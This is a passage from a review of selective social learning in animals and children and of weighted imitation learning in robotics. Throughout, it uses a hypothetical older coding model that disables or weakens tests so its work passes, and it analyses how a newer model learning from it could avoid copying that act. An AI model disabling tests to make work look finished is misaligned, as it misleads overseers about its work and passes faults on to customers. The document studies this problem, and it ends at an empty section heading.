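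Researchers disagree about whether flycatchers judge tits this way. Slagsvold and Wiebe (2021), in *No evidence that nest site choice in Pied Flycatchers is mediated*, tried a similar experiment in Norway with symbols that differed in shape instead of size. Over four breeding seasons, 24 flycatchers nested behind the same symbol as the tits and 30 behind the other one, and the number of eggs or chicks in the tits' nest made no clear difference to their choice. In 264 hours of film, only three male flycatchers and no females entered a tit's nest box. Going in is risky because tits sometimes kill flycatchers they find inside. It may also reveal little, because tits often cover their eggs during laying. Slagsvold and Wiebe could see no eggs in half the nests they checked at that stage.

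Animals can learn to reject a teacher's cues by simple association, without an evolved rule for judging teachers. Reader (2016), in *Animal social learning*, describes bees that learned in this way either to approach or to avoid flower colours that a social cue had marked. But the animal has to experience what happens after following the cue, which is a serious drawback if the result can be fatal. Reader expects animals to evolve inborn biases where errors are very harmful or where there are few chances to learn.

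### Success and rank

A learner may use payoffs to decide whether to copy its teacher. The economist Karl Schlag described three rules of this kind. Under *proportional imitation*, the learner is more likely to copy the further the teacher's payoff exceeds its own. Under *proportional observation*, it considers only the teacher's payoff. Under *proportional reservation*, it considers only its own payoff and is more likely to copy when that payoff is low.

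*Testing differential use of payoff-biased social learning strategies in children and chimpanzees* (Vale, Flynn and colleagues, 2017) compared these rules in 90 children aged four and five and 69 captive chimpanzees. In the first of two experiments, participants learned to exchange one kind of token for a reward, watched a trained member of their group exchange a second kind, and then could use both. For children, the poor reward was one small sticker and the good reward was four sparkly stickers. For chimpanzees, the poor reward was a piece of carrot and the good reward was four pieces of apple.

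The children seemed to weigh both payoffs, as in proportional imitation. Vale and colleagues' estimates imply that raising the demonstrated token's reward from poor to good multiplied the odds of a child using it by about ten, but the plausible range is 1.4 to 77. Choices also varied widely between children and between groups, and a statistical model that left out the rewards predicted them almost as well as one that included them. In the second experiment, which had no trained demonstrator, the children relied on other people's payoffs and ignored their own earlier experience. The chimpanzees used only their own experience, which fits proportional reservation. Both species still took up the better token when there was one.

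Proportional reservation would be a poor rule for the new coding model, because the new model would copy the older one most when its own attempts fail, and the older model is least safe when tests fail.

Wild vervet monkeys in South Africa appear to use both payoff and rank when learning from others. In *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021) gave two groups an unfamiliar food, peanuts in their shells, and recorded who watched whom. The monkeys cracked the shells by hand, by biting the top or by biting the side. In the larger group, 25 monkeys opened 2,104 peanuts and failed to open another 1,401. Successful side bites made up 46.8% of all attempts, successful top bites 8.1% and successful hand-cracking 5.1%. These shares depend on how often the monkeys used each technique as well as how often it worked. Canteloup and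 colleagues nevertheless identify the side bite as the most successful technique, and it became the most common.

The researchers then compared statistical models of how each monkey chose its next technique, using a score in which lower is better. A model with individual learning alone scored 4,921. Adding a preference for techniques that the monkey had seen succeed lowered the score to 4,757, while adding a preference for high-ranking demonstrators instead lowered it to 4,780. A model that combined several preferences did best, at 4,708. Rank is a less dependable guide than observed success because it may have nothing to do with the task. The first monkey in the larger group to open a peanut was a low-ranking male who had recently joined, and a learner that watched only high-ranking monkeys would have missed his example.

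Animals may take others' payoffs into account only in some circumstances. Canteloup and colleagues cite great tits that found a better foraging technique by following the majority and learning from their own results, without copying according to others' payoffs. But *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs* (Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin, 2024) found that birds new to an area did learn from others' payoffs when their environment changed.

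### Children and inaccurate speakers

Psychologists usually test children's trust with words, because a child who does not know an object's name has to rely on someone else for it. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. The two then gave conflicting names for an object the child had never seen. Four-year-olds tended to ask the accurate speaker and accept the answer, while three-year-olds showed no reliable preference. In a second experiment, the unreliable speaker admitted to not knowing the names instead of giving wrong ones, and both age groups preferred the speaker who knew them.

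Children weigh a teacher's record against other cues, such as age. Kendal and colleagues report that children learning a skill would rather copy an adult than another child, even when the other child seems to know more about the task. But when Jaswal and Neely (2006) tested word learning in *Adults Don't Always Know Best*, preschoolers preferred a child who had been accurate over an adult who had made mistakes. Open mistakes may reduce children's trust in an adult more than a mere lack of knowledge does, though the difference between learning skills and learning words could also explain the results.

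### How far distrust spreads

If a teacher is wrong about one thing, the learner has to decide whether to distrust it about others. *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence* (Koenig and Jaswal, 2011) suggests that preschoolers generalize distrust more broadly than trust. Children preferred to learn the names of unfamiliar dogs from a speaker who had shown expert knowledge of dogs, but had no such preference for the names of man-made objects. When a speaker had been wrong about dogs, children preferred to learn the names of both dogs and objects from someone else.

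Children do not always generalise this broadly. Kushnir, Vredenburgh and Schneider (2013) found in *Who Can Help Me Fix This Toy?* that preschoolers turned to a person who had shown skill at fixing toys when they needed another toy fixed, but not when they wanted to know an object's name. The children had two distinct kinds of competence to compare, which may make the two easier to keep apart.

Which response is better depends on why the teacher went wrong. A teacher who never learned the names of dogs may still know the names of tools, so a learner who stops listening altogether loses good information. Broad distrust is sensible when a teacher makes up answers when unsure, because that is likely to happen on any subject. The company cannot tell from the disabled tests alone which kind of problem the older coding model has. If the model switches off tests because of one peculiarity in how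 it learned to handle them, its other work may be sound. If it has a general tendency to make its work look finished, the company should also worry about its documentation and security checks.

### Skill and goodwill

A teacher can also be competent and ill-intentioned. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that children as young as three preferred the word of a kind speaker to that of an unkind one. Children understood that what a known liar told them was false only from about age four. At about the same age, they began to recognise a lie when they knew that the speaker meant to deceive them, and they kept getting better at this over the next two years. A young child can therefore avoid unkind people without understanding how they might mislead.

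Children sometimes have to choose between a teacher's expertise and kindness. In *When Do Children Trust the Expert?* (2013), Landrum, Mills and Johnston asked preschoolers to choose between conflicting claims from two experts, only one of whom had relevant expertise. Children often sided with the wrong expert if that person was nice and the right one was mean. In another experiment, they sided with a nice person who had no expertise over a mean expert, and credited the nice person with the knowledge.

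Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) found a different pattern among older preschoolers in *The Role of Epistemic and Social Characteristics in Children's Selective Trust*, a broader survey that pooled 88 experiments on children aged three to six. When the better-informed speaker also had worse social qualities, three-year-olds showed no preference for that speaker, but four- to six-year-olds consistently preferred the better-informed one. The experiments included social qualities other than kindness, so the older children's choices do not show that they would overlook real malice.

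Valuing a teacher's knowledge over kindness makes sense if an unkind expert is merely unpleasant, but it is dangerous if the expert would use that knowledge against the learner. Kindness is also weak evidence of safety, because a friendly teacher can do harm without meaning to. The older coding model would pass tests of both knowledge and kindness, since its programs are good and its reports show no hostility.

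### A rare dangerous act by a good teacher

Most teachers are right about some things and wrong about others. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau et al., 2007) varied how often two speakers named familiar objects correctly. Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker only if that speaker had made no mistakes. Four-year-olds also preferred a speaker who was right 75% of the time to one who was right 25% of the time. The younger children seemed to distrust anyone who made a single error, while the older ones kept track of how often each speaker was wrong.

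Neither habit accounts for how much harm an error does. In these experiments a wrong name did no damage, so counting errors was enough. When errors differ in severity, a learner that only counts them can pick the wrong teacher. In the earlier coding example, a sound act is worth 1 and disabling a test is worth −20. The older model behaves soundly in 98% of all tasks and disables a test in the rest, so copying it everywhere is worth an average of 0.58 per task. A second model that produces good code in only 90% of tasks, and nothing usable in the rest, would be worth 0.90. A learner that counted errors would still choose the older model, because it makes fewer of them.

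A rare fault is also easy to miss. If the older model disables a test in 2% of tasks, a learner that watches 34 tasks has an even chance of seeing it happen at least once, and a learner needs to watch about 150 for a 95% chance. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 tasks, a 95% chance requires watching about 3,000. These figures assume that the learner recognises the fault when it sees it, which nobody can do from the older model's reports.

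Once the learner knows about the fault, if it judges the teacher as a whole, it can only copy everything or copy nothing. Distrusting the older model only after failed tests scores 0.84, better than either, but the learner also discards the sound repairs, which were nine out of ten. If it could identify the disabled tests and copy everything else, it would score 0.98.

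## How animals and children judge the act

A learner that can recognise a teacher's bad acts can keep imitating the good ones. It can trust the teacher in general, check each act against its own evidence, and refuse to copy an act only when the evidence clearly contradicts it. To test whether very young children do this, psychologists have had mothers give their children bad advice.

### Infants on slopes

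Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues (2008), in *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months on a carpeted walkway with a middle section that could tilt. Infants of that age differ greatly in how well they walk, so the team first found the steepest slope that each infant could walk down at least two times out of three. They did this by making the slope steeper after a success and shallower after repeated failures. This borderline slope ranged from 12 to 40 degrees. A slope ten degrees shallower than an infant's own borderline counted as safe, and one ten degrees steeper counted as risky. Infants also faced slopes of 4 and 50 degrees.

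The mothers then sat at the far end and either encouraged their infants to walk down or discouraged them, in separate blocks of trials. The team let them use any words, gestures and expressions, but told them to ignore how steep the slope was. They managed this well. When 18 members of the laboratory watched clips of the mothers without seeing the slope, they identified the message 89% of the time but could only guess at the level of risk. There were no toys or snacks to tempt the infants, and an experimenter walked beside them to catch them if they fell.

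Infants tried to walk down safe slopes on 91% of trials and risky slopes on 12%, and their mothers' advice did not reliably change either figure. On borderline slopes, they tried on 74% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 27% when their mothers discouraged them. Nineteen of the 24 infants showed this effect, four ignored their mothers throughout, and none obeyed on every slope.

The infants noticed their mothers' advice even when they did not follow it. They took about ten seconds to decide when their mothers discouraged them and about four when encouraged, and discouragement was followed by longer hesitation even on slopes where the advice did not change their decision. However, the sample was narrow. Most families were white, middle-class and highly educated, and the team excluded another 22 infants, nearly all because they became fussy or did not finish.

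The team had to fit the slopes to each infant, because with only the 4-degree and 50-degree slopes they would have concluded that infants never take advice. The best-known earlier experiment had the opposite problem. It placed 12-month-olds at the edge of an apparent 30-centimetre drop covered with safety glass, and 74% crossed when their mothers looked joyful, while none crossed when their mothers looked afraid. A later experiment with a similar drop did not reproduce this result, as most infants stayed put even when their mothers looked happy. Both experiments used one height for every infant, so nobody could tell which infants were uncertain.

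The mothers' advice on the slopes was also worthless, because it did not depend on the risk. In the trials where mothers gave encouragement, they urged their infants down 50-degree slopes, and the infants usually refused to walk. Yet the infants tended to follow their mothers' advice on borderline slopes. They seem to have judged each act without losing much trust in the teacher. Judging acts this way stops gross errors but lets through errors that the learner cannot judge, which can still do harm. Nearly half of the infants' failed attempts happened on borderline slopes.

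### Weighing evidence against advice

The infants' behaviour resembles a simple rule for combining two sources of information. Let p be the learner's own estimate of the chance that an act will succeed, and let a be the probability that the teacher's advice is right. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the learner and the teacher make their mistakes independently, then

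odds after encouragement = [p / (1 − p)] × [a / (1 − a)]

odds after discouragement = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)].

Suppose a mother is right 80% of the time. Her advice then multiplies or divides the odds by four.

| Slope | Infant's own estimate | After encouragement | After discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Borderline | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Risky | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

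Advice barely changes a learner's estimate when the learner is confident, but settles it when the learner is undecided. The infants' attempt rates at the borderline are about what this rule gives if they were undecided and treated their mothers as right nearly three-quarters of the time. The match is only suggestive, because an attempt rate measures behavior rather than belief.

Kendal, Coolen and Laland, in *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information*, describe a similar model from biology by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. An animal must decide which of two environments it is in. It acts on its own evidence if that evidence strongly favours either one, and otherwise copies others. The odds rule gives the same result when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For example, if the teacher is right 80% of the time, a learner should follow its own judgement when its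 estimate is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and follow the teacher in between.

Unequal stakes change this. If a success is worth 1 and a failure −20, as in the coding example, and doing nothing is worth 0, the learner should act only when the chance of success exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. An undecided learner should therefore act on a teacher's encouragement only if the teacher is right more than about 95% of the time. The infants had much less to lose, because somebody caught them.

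When the learner has to estimate a quantity, it can take an average in which each source counts in proportion to its precision:

estimate = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the learner's and the teacher's estimates and s₁ and s₂ their typical errors. Suppose an infant judges that it can manage a slope of 20 degrees, give or take 2, and its mother thinks 30, give or take 4. The combined estimate is 22 degrees, because the infant's typical error is half as large, which makes its judgement four times as precise and gives it four times the weight.

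Both formulas need a correct figure for the learner's own reliability. A learner that overestimates it will reject good advice.

### Learners that do not know what they do not know

Experienced infants adjust well when their abilities change. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which 18-month-olds wore slippery Teflon-soled shoes. The shoes made it uncertain whether the infants could manage slopes of up to 15 degrees, which they could usually handle, and they began to follow their mothers' advice on these slopes and even on flat ground.

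Infants who have just learned to walk are much worse at this. Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2008), in *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, compared 26 crawlers and 25 walkers, all about 12 months old. Both groups had crawled for more than three months on average, but the walkers had walked for little more than one. On slopes ten degrees beyond their ability, crawlers tried to crawl down on 15% of trials and walkers tried to walk down on 75%. At 50 degrees the figures were 2% and 58%. When their mothers told them not to walk down the 50-degree slope, the walkers did somewhat better, but they still stepped over the edge on 48% of trials.

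The crawlers made the opposite mistake. On a gentle 4-degree slope that all of them could manage, their attempts fell from 98% of trials when their mothers encouraged them to 75% when their mothers discouraged them. Bad advice made them avoid a safe slope more often, which is a much less harmful error than falling.

Infants' good judgement about slopes did not transfer from crawling to walking. Adolph and colleagues mention earlier work that alternated the infants' starting position from trial to trial. The same infants avoided a steep slope when they started on hands and knees but fell down it when they started upright. So a learner that can overrule its teacher in one task may not be able to do so in a closely related one.

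Karasik and colleagues repeated the comparison with sheer drops of up to 90 centimetres. Their 30 infants included nine experienced walkers aged 18 months, who followed their mothers' advice only when a drop was near the limit of their ability. The ten novice walkers, aged 12 months, used advice inconsistently. On drops six centimetres beyond their ability, they tried to walk off on 55% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 64% when their mothers discouraged them. At 90 centimetres, which is taller than the infants, the figures were 45% and 30%. These percentages are rough because the groups were small, but the novices clearly fell often despite good advice.

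The novices did respond to their mothers' warnings. Infants in all three groups hesitated almost twice as long when discouraged. Karasik and colleagues suggest that novice walkers fail to recognise that they do not know what to do. That would matter because, by the odds rule, if an infant is wrongly 98% sure that it can walk off a ledge without falling, a warning from a mother who is right 80% of the time lowers its confidence only to 92%. The mother would have to be right more than 98% of the time before the infant thought a fall more likely than not.

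A learner can therefore safely overrule a teacher only on matters it can judge well, and it should seek advice on the rest. The new coding model faces this limit if it screens the older model's acts itself. It might reject the deletion of a test, which is easy to recognise, but accept a test the older model has rewritten to check less, if it has not yet learned what that test was for.

### Fish that switch between sources

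Some fish also weigh their own experience against what they see others do. In *Nine-spined sticklebacks exploit the most reliable source*, van Bergen, Coolen and Laland (2004) trained sticklebacks in a tank with a feeder at each end. One feeder delivered worms three times as often as the other. The same feeder was the richer one in all 18 training sessions for some fish, but in only 14 (78%) or 10 (56%) for others. Each fish then watched other sticklebacks feed at both ends with the feeding rates reversed, so what it saw contradicted its training. The team then removed the food and the other fish and recorded which feeder the observer visited first.

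Of the fish with perfectly consistent experience, 19 out of 23 trusted it over the demonstration they had just seen. Only 10 out of 20 did so when their experience was 78% consistent, and 7 out of 20 when it was 56% consistent. The 56% group had probably never learned which feeder was better, because it showed no clear preference before the demonstration. The 78% group followed the demonstrators less than fish with no experience of their own did, so its weaker evidence still had some influence.

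The second experiment varied how old the fish's information was. All the fish had consistent training, then saw the contradictory demonstration one, three, five or seven days later.

| Days since training | Fish that followed their own experience |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 of 23 |
| 3 | 13 of 22 |
| 5 | 10 of 20 |
| 7 | 4 of 22 |

Forgetting could explain the last row, but van Bergen and colleagues think it unlikely because a related stickleback remembers feeding places for up to eight days. Trusting old information less makes sense if the feeders might have changed. If the rich and poor feeders swap with probability c each day, then information that was right t days ago is still right with probability

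[1 + (1 − 2c)^t] / 2.

If c is 0.05, that is 0.95 after one day, 0.86 after three and 0.74 after seven. If watching other fish gives the right answer 80% of the time, a fish should switch to following them after about five days. These values are invented, but the fish followed a similar pattern.

When the sources disagreed, the fish could have visited both feeders to check. Those with poorer information did so no more often than the rest during the 90 seconds the team recorded. Sticklebacks are vulnerable to predators in open water, so checking directly may normally be too dangerous.

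An animal's choice of information source depends on risk as well as reliability. Kendal, Coolen and Laland describe guppies that had learned to find food behind an opaque barrier and then saw other guppies feeding in the open. Going behind the barrier meant losing sight of the shoal, which exposes a guppy to predators, so they fed in the open instead. When there was no barrier, similar guppies ignored the others and relied on their own knowledge, which was no more accurate but was safer to use.

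Discomfort can also increase copying when it is irrelevant to the decision. Kendal, Coolen and Laland report an experiment in which rats lived either in normal cages or on a hard floor with constant light and too much heat. The uncomfortable rats ate more of the food that a companion had eaten, although their housing gave them no information about food. A rule such as "copy when dissatisfied" is easy to follow, but it can make a learner less likely to reject acts that have nothing to do with the problem.

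### A costly route that outlasted its teachers

Copying can prevent a learner from getting the evidence it needs to judge an act for itself. In *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy*, Laland and Williams (1998) trained small groups of guppies to reach a feeder by either a short route or a long one that took more energy. They then replaced the trained fish one at a time with untrained ones. Three days after the last trained fish had left, the founders' training still influenced the groups. Untrained fish that swam with founders trained on the long route also took longer to learn the short one than fish that foraged alone.

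The guppies may have taken the long route to stay with the group, since a guppy on its own is in more danger, and not because they believed the route was better. Bates and Chappell (2002), in *Inhibition of optimal behavior by social transmission in the guppy*, repeated the experiment with founders trained on the long route and found that the inhibition depended on shoaling, the fish's tendency to keep together. If the guppies followed for safety, the long route may have been worth taking for a fish that would otherwise swim alone, even though the whole group would have done better to switch.

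Guppies can drop an arbitrary part of what they have copied once their companions are gone, while keeping the useful part. Brown and Laland (2002), in *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy*, let untrained guppies escape a threat alongside trained ones, which always used one of two escape routes. The untrained fish nearly always took the same route. After the trained fish had left, they used both routes equally, but they still escaped faster than fish that had not had trained companions.

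The untrained fish in Laland and Williams's experiment always had companions because the team replaced only one fish at a time. A chain of models may have the same weakness if each learns from the last and none tries the task another way. The older coding model's habits could then persist long after the company stops using it, because no later model has produced evidence against them.

### Copying steps that do nothing

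The guppies had no evidence that a better route existed, but children sometimes copy a useless step even when they can see that it does nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching*, Horner and Whiten (2005) found that chimpanzees differ from children in this respect. They showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where a barrier stopped it from reaching the reward, and then got the reward out by putting the stick through an opening in the front.

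The chimpanzees copied both steps when the box was opaque. When a transparent box let them see the barrier, they tended to skip the useless first step and go straight to the opening. Like the infants on slopes, they used their own evidence when they could judge the act and otherwise relied on the teacher. The children copied the useless step with both boxes.

Children may copy useless steps because they misunderstand how the object works. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed in *The hidden structure of overimitation* that when children see an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object, they automatically take every step to be part of what makes it work. The team first trained preschoolers to point out unnecessary steps, such as touching a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for getting it right. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar puzzle boxes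 with some useless steps. They copied these steps even when the experimenter seemed to be in a hurry and when they had been warned against doing anything unnecessary. They copied them less when the useless step involved a separate object that did not touch the box. This last result favours the proposed explanation, since children do not expect a mechanical action to work without contact.

Poor causal understanding can't fully explain why people copy useless steps. In *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning* (2011), Kenward, Karlsson and Persson found that most five-year-olds did not describe the useless step as necessary for reaching the goal, although most did describe a comparable useful step that way. In *From over-imitation to super-copying* (2011), McGuigan, Makinson and Whiten found that adults copied useless steps more faithfully than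 young children did, even though adults should be better at seeing that a step is useless.

Kenward and colleagues think that children see the useless step as part of how one is supposed to do the task. If so, children should object when somebody else leaves the step out. In *Why do children overimitate?*, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children criticised a puppet for skipping useless steps. They did so more often when the adult had presented the sequence as a conventional activity than as a way to get a result. A child who merely thought the step was mechanically necessary would have had more reason to object in the second case.

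A third possibility is that children copy to get on with the person in front of them. In *Imitation in young children* (2011), Nielsen and Blank had two adults open the same box, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the box to the child. Children copied the useless steps more when the adult who had performed them stayed. They had seen the efficient method in both cases, so their knowledge of the box cannot explain the difference. But a wish to please does not easily explain why the children in Lyons and colleagues' experiment disregarded a direct request to leave out useless steps.

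These explanations are compatible, and each accounts for results that the others do not, but they have different consequences for a learner with a partly unsafe teacher. Better knowledge of how things work would correct a causal mistake, but it would not stop a learner from copying an act it considers the proper way to behave. A learner trained by behaviour cloning copies useless steps simply because it is trained to match the teacher.

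### When useless steps become costly

The useless steps in most of these experiments take the child a few seconds at most. If children copy them only because they are so quick, they should stop when copying has a larger downside, but the evidence is mixed. In *The scope and limits of overimitation* (2011), Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues found that children kept copying useless steps even when doing so put them at a disadvantage, as in a race against a competitor. But Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016), in *Rational over-imitation*, found that preschoolers copied them more selectively when doing so meant losing materials.

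The two results may differ because a child can see a material loss at the moment of acting, whereas the loss in a race is a delay, which is easy to overlook. If so, a learner would be least likely to filter out acts whose harm appears later or falls on somebody else. Disabling a test is one such act, because it saves work immediately and the fault reaches customers later. No ethical experiment could let children copy a truly dangerous step, so how far overimitation extends to serious harm remains unknown.

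### Judging an act by the teacher's circumstances

A learner may also consider why the teacher acted as it did. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested this with 14-month-olds in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*. The infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead, with her hands either free or occupied holding a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands touched the lamp with their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her with occupied hands.

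Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants consider the adult's constraints. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free presumably has a reason, so the method may be worth copying. If her hands are busy, she is only using her head as a substitute, which an infant with free hands does not need to do.

Other researchers have offered simpler explanations that don't require infants to reason about why the adult used her head. In *Imitation in infancy* (2011), Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues argued that infants copy the head touch when they can match the adult's posture. Infants have to put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, and the adult with free hands had hers on the table too. In *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants* (2012), Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues argued that the blanket distracted infants from what the adult did with her head.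 Their experiments linked the difference between the groups to how distracting the scene was.

Chimpanzees provide some support for the original interpretation. Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues (2007) reported in *Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally* that chimpanzees raised by humans were more likely to copy an unusual method when the demonstrator had freely chosen it. They tested only a few animals, all with an unusual upbringing, so the result may not hold for chimpanzees in general.

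Even if infants do reason this way, the strategy offers limited protection against the older coding model. That model usually disables a test when it has failed to repair the program. A learner that recognised this would treat disabling the test as a substitute for a repair, and would not copy it when it could repair the program itself. But when it could not, it would be in the same position as its teacher, and disabling the test would seem reasonable.

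## Imitation learning that weights or rejects demonstrations

In behaviour cloning, the learner doesn't judge the teacher or the act, so developers who know that some demonstrations are bad have to build that knowledge into the training. They usually weight each demonstration, which is roughly equivalent to a child's selective trust. Most of the research comes from robotics, where ordinary people show a robot what to do and often make mistakes.

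### Adding weights to the loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For behaviour cloning it is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where aᵢ is the action the teacher took in situation sᵢ, n is the number of such pairs, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to that action. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, derive this loss from the KL divergence between the policy the teacher meant to show and the learner's policy, with the teacher's in first place. The derivation assumes that the data come from the intended policy. If they include mistakes, the same loss trains the learner to reproduce the mistakes.

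Weighted behaviour cloning multiplies each term by a weight:

L = −(1/n) Σ wᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

A weight of 1 gives the pair its full influence, and a weight of 0 removes it, as developers do when they filter a language model's training data. The developer can set a weight for each action, each part of a demonstration or each whole demonstration.

Suppose three drivers show a self-driving car how to take the same bend, at 40, 44 and 90 km/h. If the policy predicts a single speed and assumes normally distributed errors with fixed variance, the loss is smallest at the weighted average, Σwᵢaᵢ / Σwᵢ, where aᵢ is driver i's speed and wᵢ is the weight on that demonstration. If the policy can represent several distinct speeds, it chooses each one in proportion to its weight.

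| Weight of the 90 km/h demonstration | Speed, if the policy predicts one speed | Chance of driving at 90 km/h, if the policy can represent several |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 km/h | 33% |
| 0.5 | 52 km/h | 20% |
| 0.1 | 44 km/h | 5% |
| 0 | 42 km/h | 0% |

With equal weights, the simpler policy always drives at 58 km/h, a speed none of the drivers chose. The more flexible policy usually drives at a sensible speed but takes the bend at 90 km/h one time in three. If the 90 km/h demonstrations are given a weight of 0.1, it still does so about one time in 21.

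A lower weight also reduces a demonstration's influence only if other demonstrations cover similar situations. If the fast driver was the only one who took the bend in the rain, a flexible policy will learn to drive at 90 km/h in the rain whether the weight is 1 or 0.1, because it has no other demonstration to learn from there. A weight of 0 would leave the car with no example for rain. The older coding model could create the same gap if it disabled the test in every task of the hardest kind.

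### Asking people for the weights

The simplest source of weights is human judgement. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, treated a set of demonstrations as a mixture of optimal and non-optimal behaviour. They proposed that people give some of the situation-action pairs a confidence score r, the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy. If m is the share of optimal behaviour in the whole mixture, Bayes' rule gives

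frequency under the optimal policy = (r/m) × frequency in the data.

Weighting each pair by r/m therefore makes the mixed data resemble optimal data. If m is 0.6, a pair with a score r of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with a score of 0.06 gets 0.1.

Their main algorithm estimates m from the average score, then trains a classifier to predict scores for the unscored pairs. It then trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the weighted demonstrations, and rewards the learner for behaviour that this network misclassifies as a demonstration. Wu and colleagues found that scoring even a small part of the data improved imitation considerably. A variant without the classifier learned more slowly but eventually performed better.

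Wu and colleagues argue that demonstrations are easy to score because judging a performance is easier than giving one. Basketball fans, for example, can recognise a bad pass without being able to play. Sagheb and Losey are less optimistic because somebody still has to watch and grade the demonstrations, which is slow and subjective when there are thousands.

The score is also a problem when the teacher is partly unsafe, because it estimates how likely an act is to be optimal and does not measure how much harm the act does. A clumsy turn and running a red light could both score 0.1. A developer could lower the weight further for harmful acts, but the scorers would then have to know the consequences of each act as well as whether an expert would do it.

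### What the learner can reproduce

A demonstration can be good for the teacher and bad for the learner. A person controlling a robot arm may manage to pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon is likely to slip when the robot tries this by itself. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use the robot's own failures to find such demonstrations. Their method starts with demonstrations that all succeeded and has four steps:

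1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot attempt the task at several points during this training, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from the robot's posture whether an attempt will succeed.
4. Apply the classifier to the demonstrations, delete those whose average predicted chance of success is below the average for the robot's attempts, and train again on the rest.

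A classifier can learn the peculiarities of one batch of attempts. To prevent this, the team trained several classifiers, each on attempts from a different point in training, and kept the one that best predicted attempts from the final point. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, success rose from 80% with all the demonstrations to 94% with the selected ones. Without the comparison between classifiers, success reached only 89%. With fewer than 100 attempts in total, instead of 400, it reached 92%. Another method kept all the demonstrations and added the robot's successful attempts. It reached 88%, so removing unreliable examples helped more than adding good ones.

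On four tasks with real robot arms, the success rate rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. On one task, the method mostly deleted demonstrations in which the arm approached a strawberry from above and kept those in which it approached from the side. A person reviewing the data might not have seen anything wrong with either approach.

The classifier learns to predict only whether the robot will succeed. If a robot reliably fetched strawberries by sweeping a glass off the table, demonstrations of this would score well. Demonstrations of disabling a test would probably score even better, because disabling a test always produces a pass. The method could therefore delete honest demonstrations and keep dishonest ones. It also requires the learner to try what it has copied, so it is unsuitable for acts that do serious harm the first time.

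Feasibility weights avoid some of these trials by estimating whether the learner's body can perform a motion. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, asked people to demonstrate tasks with a hand-held gripper, which they could move faster and further than the robot could follow. The team had already recorded the robot following random paths and trained two models on the recordings. One model estimates which command would produce a given movement, and the other predicts where that command would take the robot. If the predicted position is far from the one the person demonstrated, the robot probably cannot make the movement. For each of six components of position and orientation, the method calculates

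feasibility = exp(−gap/σ),

where σ sets how much error to tolerate, and then averages the six values. A gap of zero gives a feasibility of 1 and a gap of half σ gives 0.61. Any step below 0.7 gets a weight of 0, and ten such steps in a row remove the whole demonstration.

Fifteen people gave demonstrations, first unaided and then with a screen and a vibrating handle that warned them about infeasible movements. Policies trained with both the warnings and feasibility weights succeeded in 90% of peg-insertion trials and 88% of circle-tracing trials. Policies trained without either succeeded in 0% and 27%. Because everyone gave their unaided demonstrations first, practice may explain part of the improvement.

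Weighting helped little once people had learned to give feasible demonstrations. Policies trained on all the demonstrations that people gave with both kinds of warning did about equally well with and without weights. When training used only the first half of these demonstrations, weighting raised success from 32% to 76% on the peg task and from 36% to 64% on the circles. Weighting seems to matter most when good data are scarce and many of the demonstrations are still bad. If the teacher can respond to feedback, improving the teacher may help more than weighting.

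*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not use the separate recordings. It gives more weight to demonstrated movements that resemble what the robot has already done during training, and the range of such movements grows as the robot improves. In a simple simulation with demonstrations at two speeds, the average weight of the feasible ones rose from 0.14 early in training to 0.92 at the end, while the average weight of the infeasible ones rose only from 0.02 to 0.14. On a real four-legged robot that had to fetch an object, the method succeeded in 70–80% of trials, compared with 10–30% for two methods without feasibility weights.

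This resembles the infants who judged slopes by their own ability to walk down them. A slope that an infant can't walk down is also dangerous to it, but a robot can easily perform many dangerous acts, such as swinging an arm into a person. Takebayashi and colleagues note that their estimate mainly covers the robot's body and leaves out obstacles and other features of its surroundings.

### Keeping the good parts of a bad demonstration

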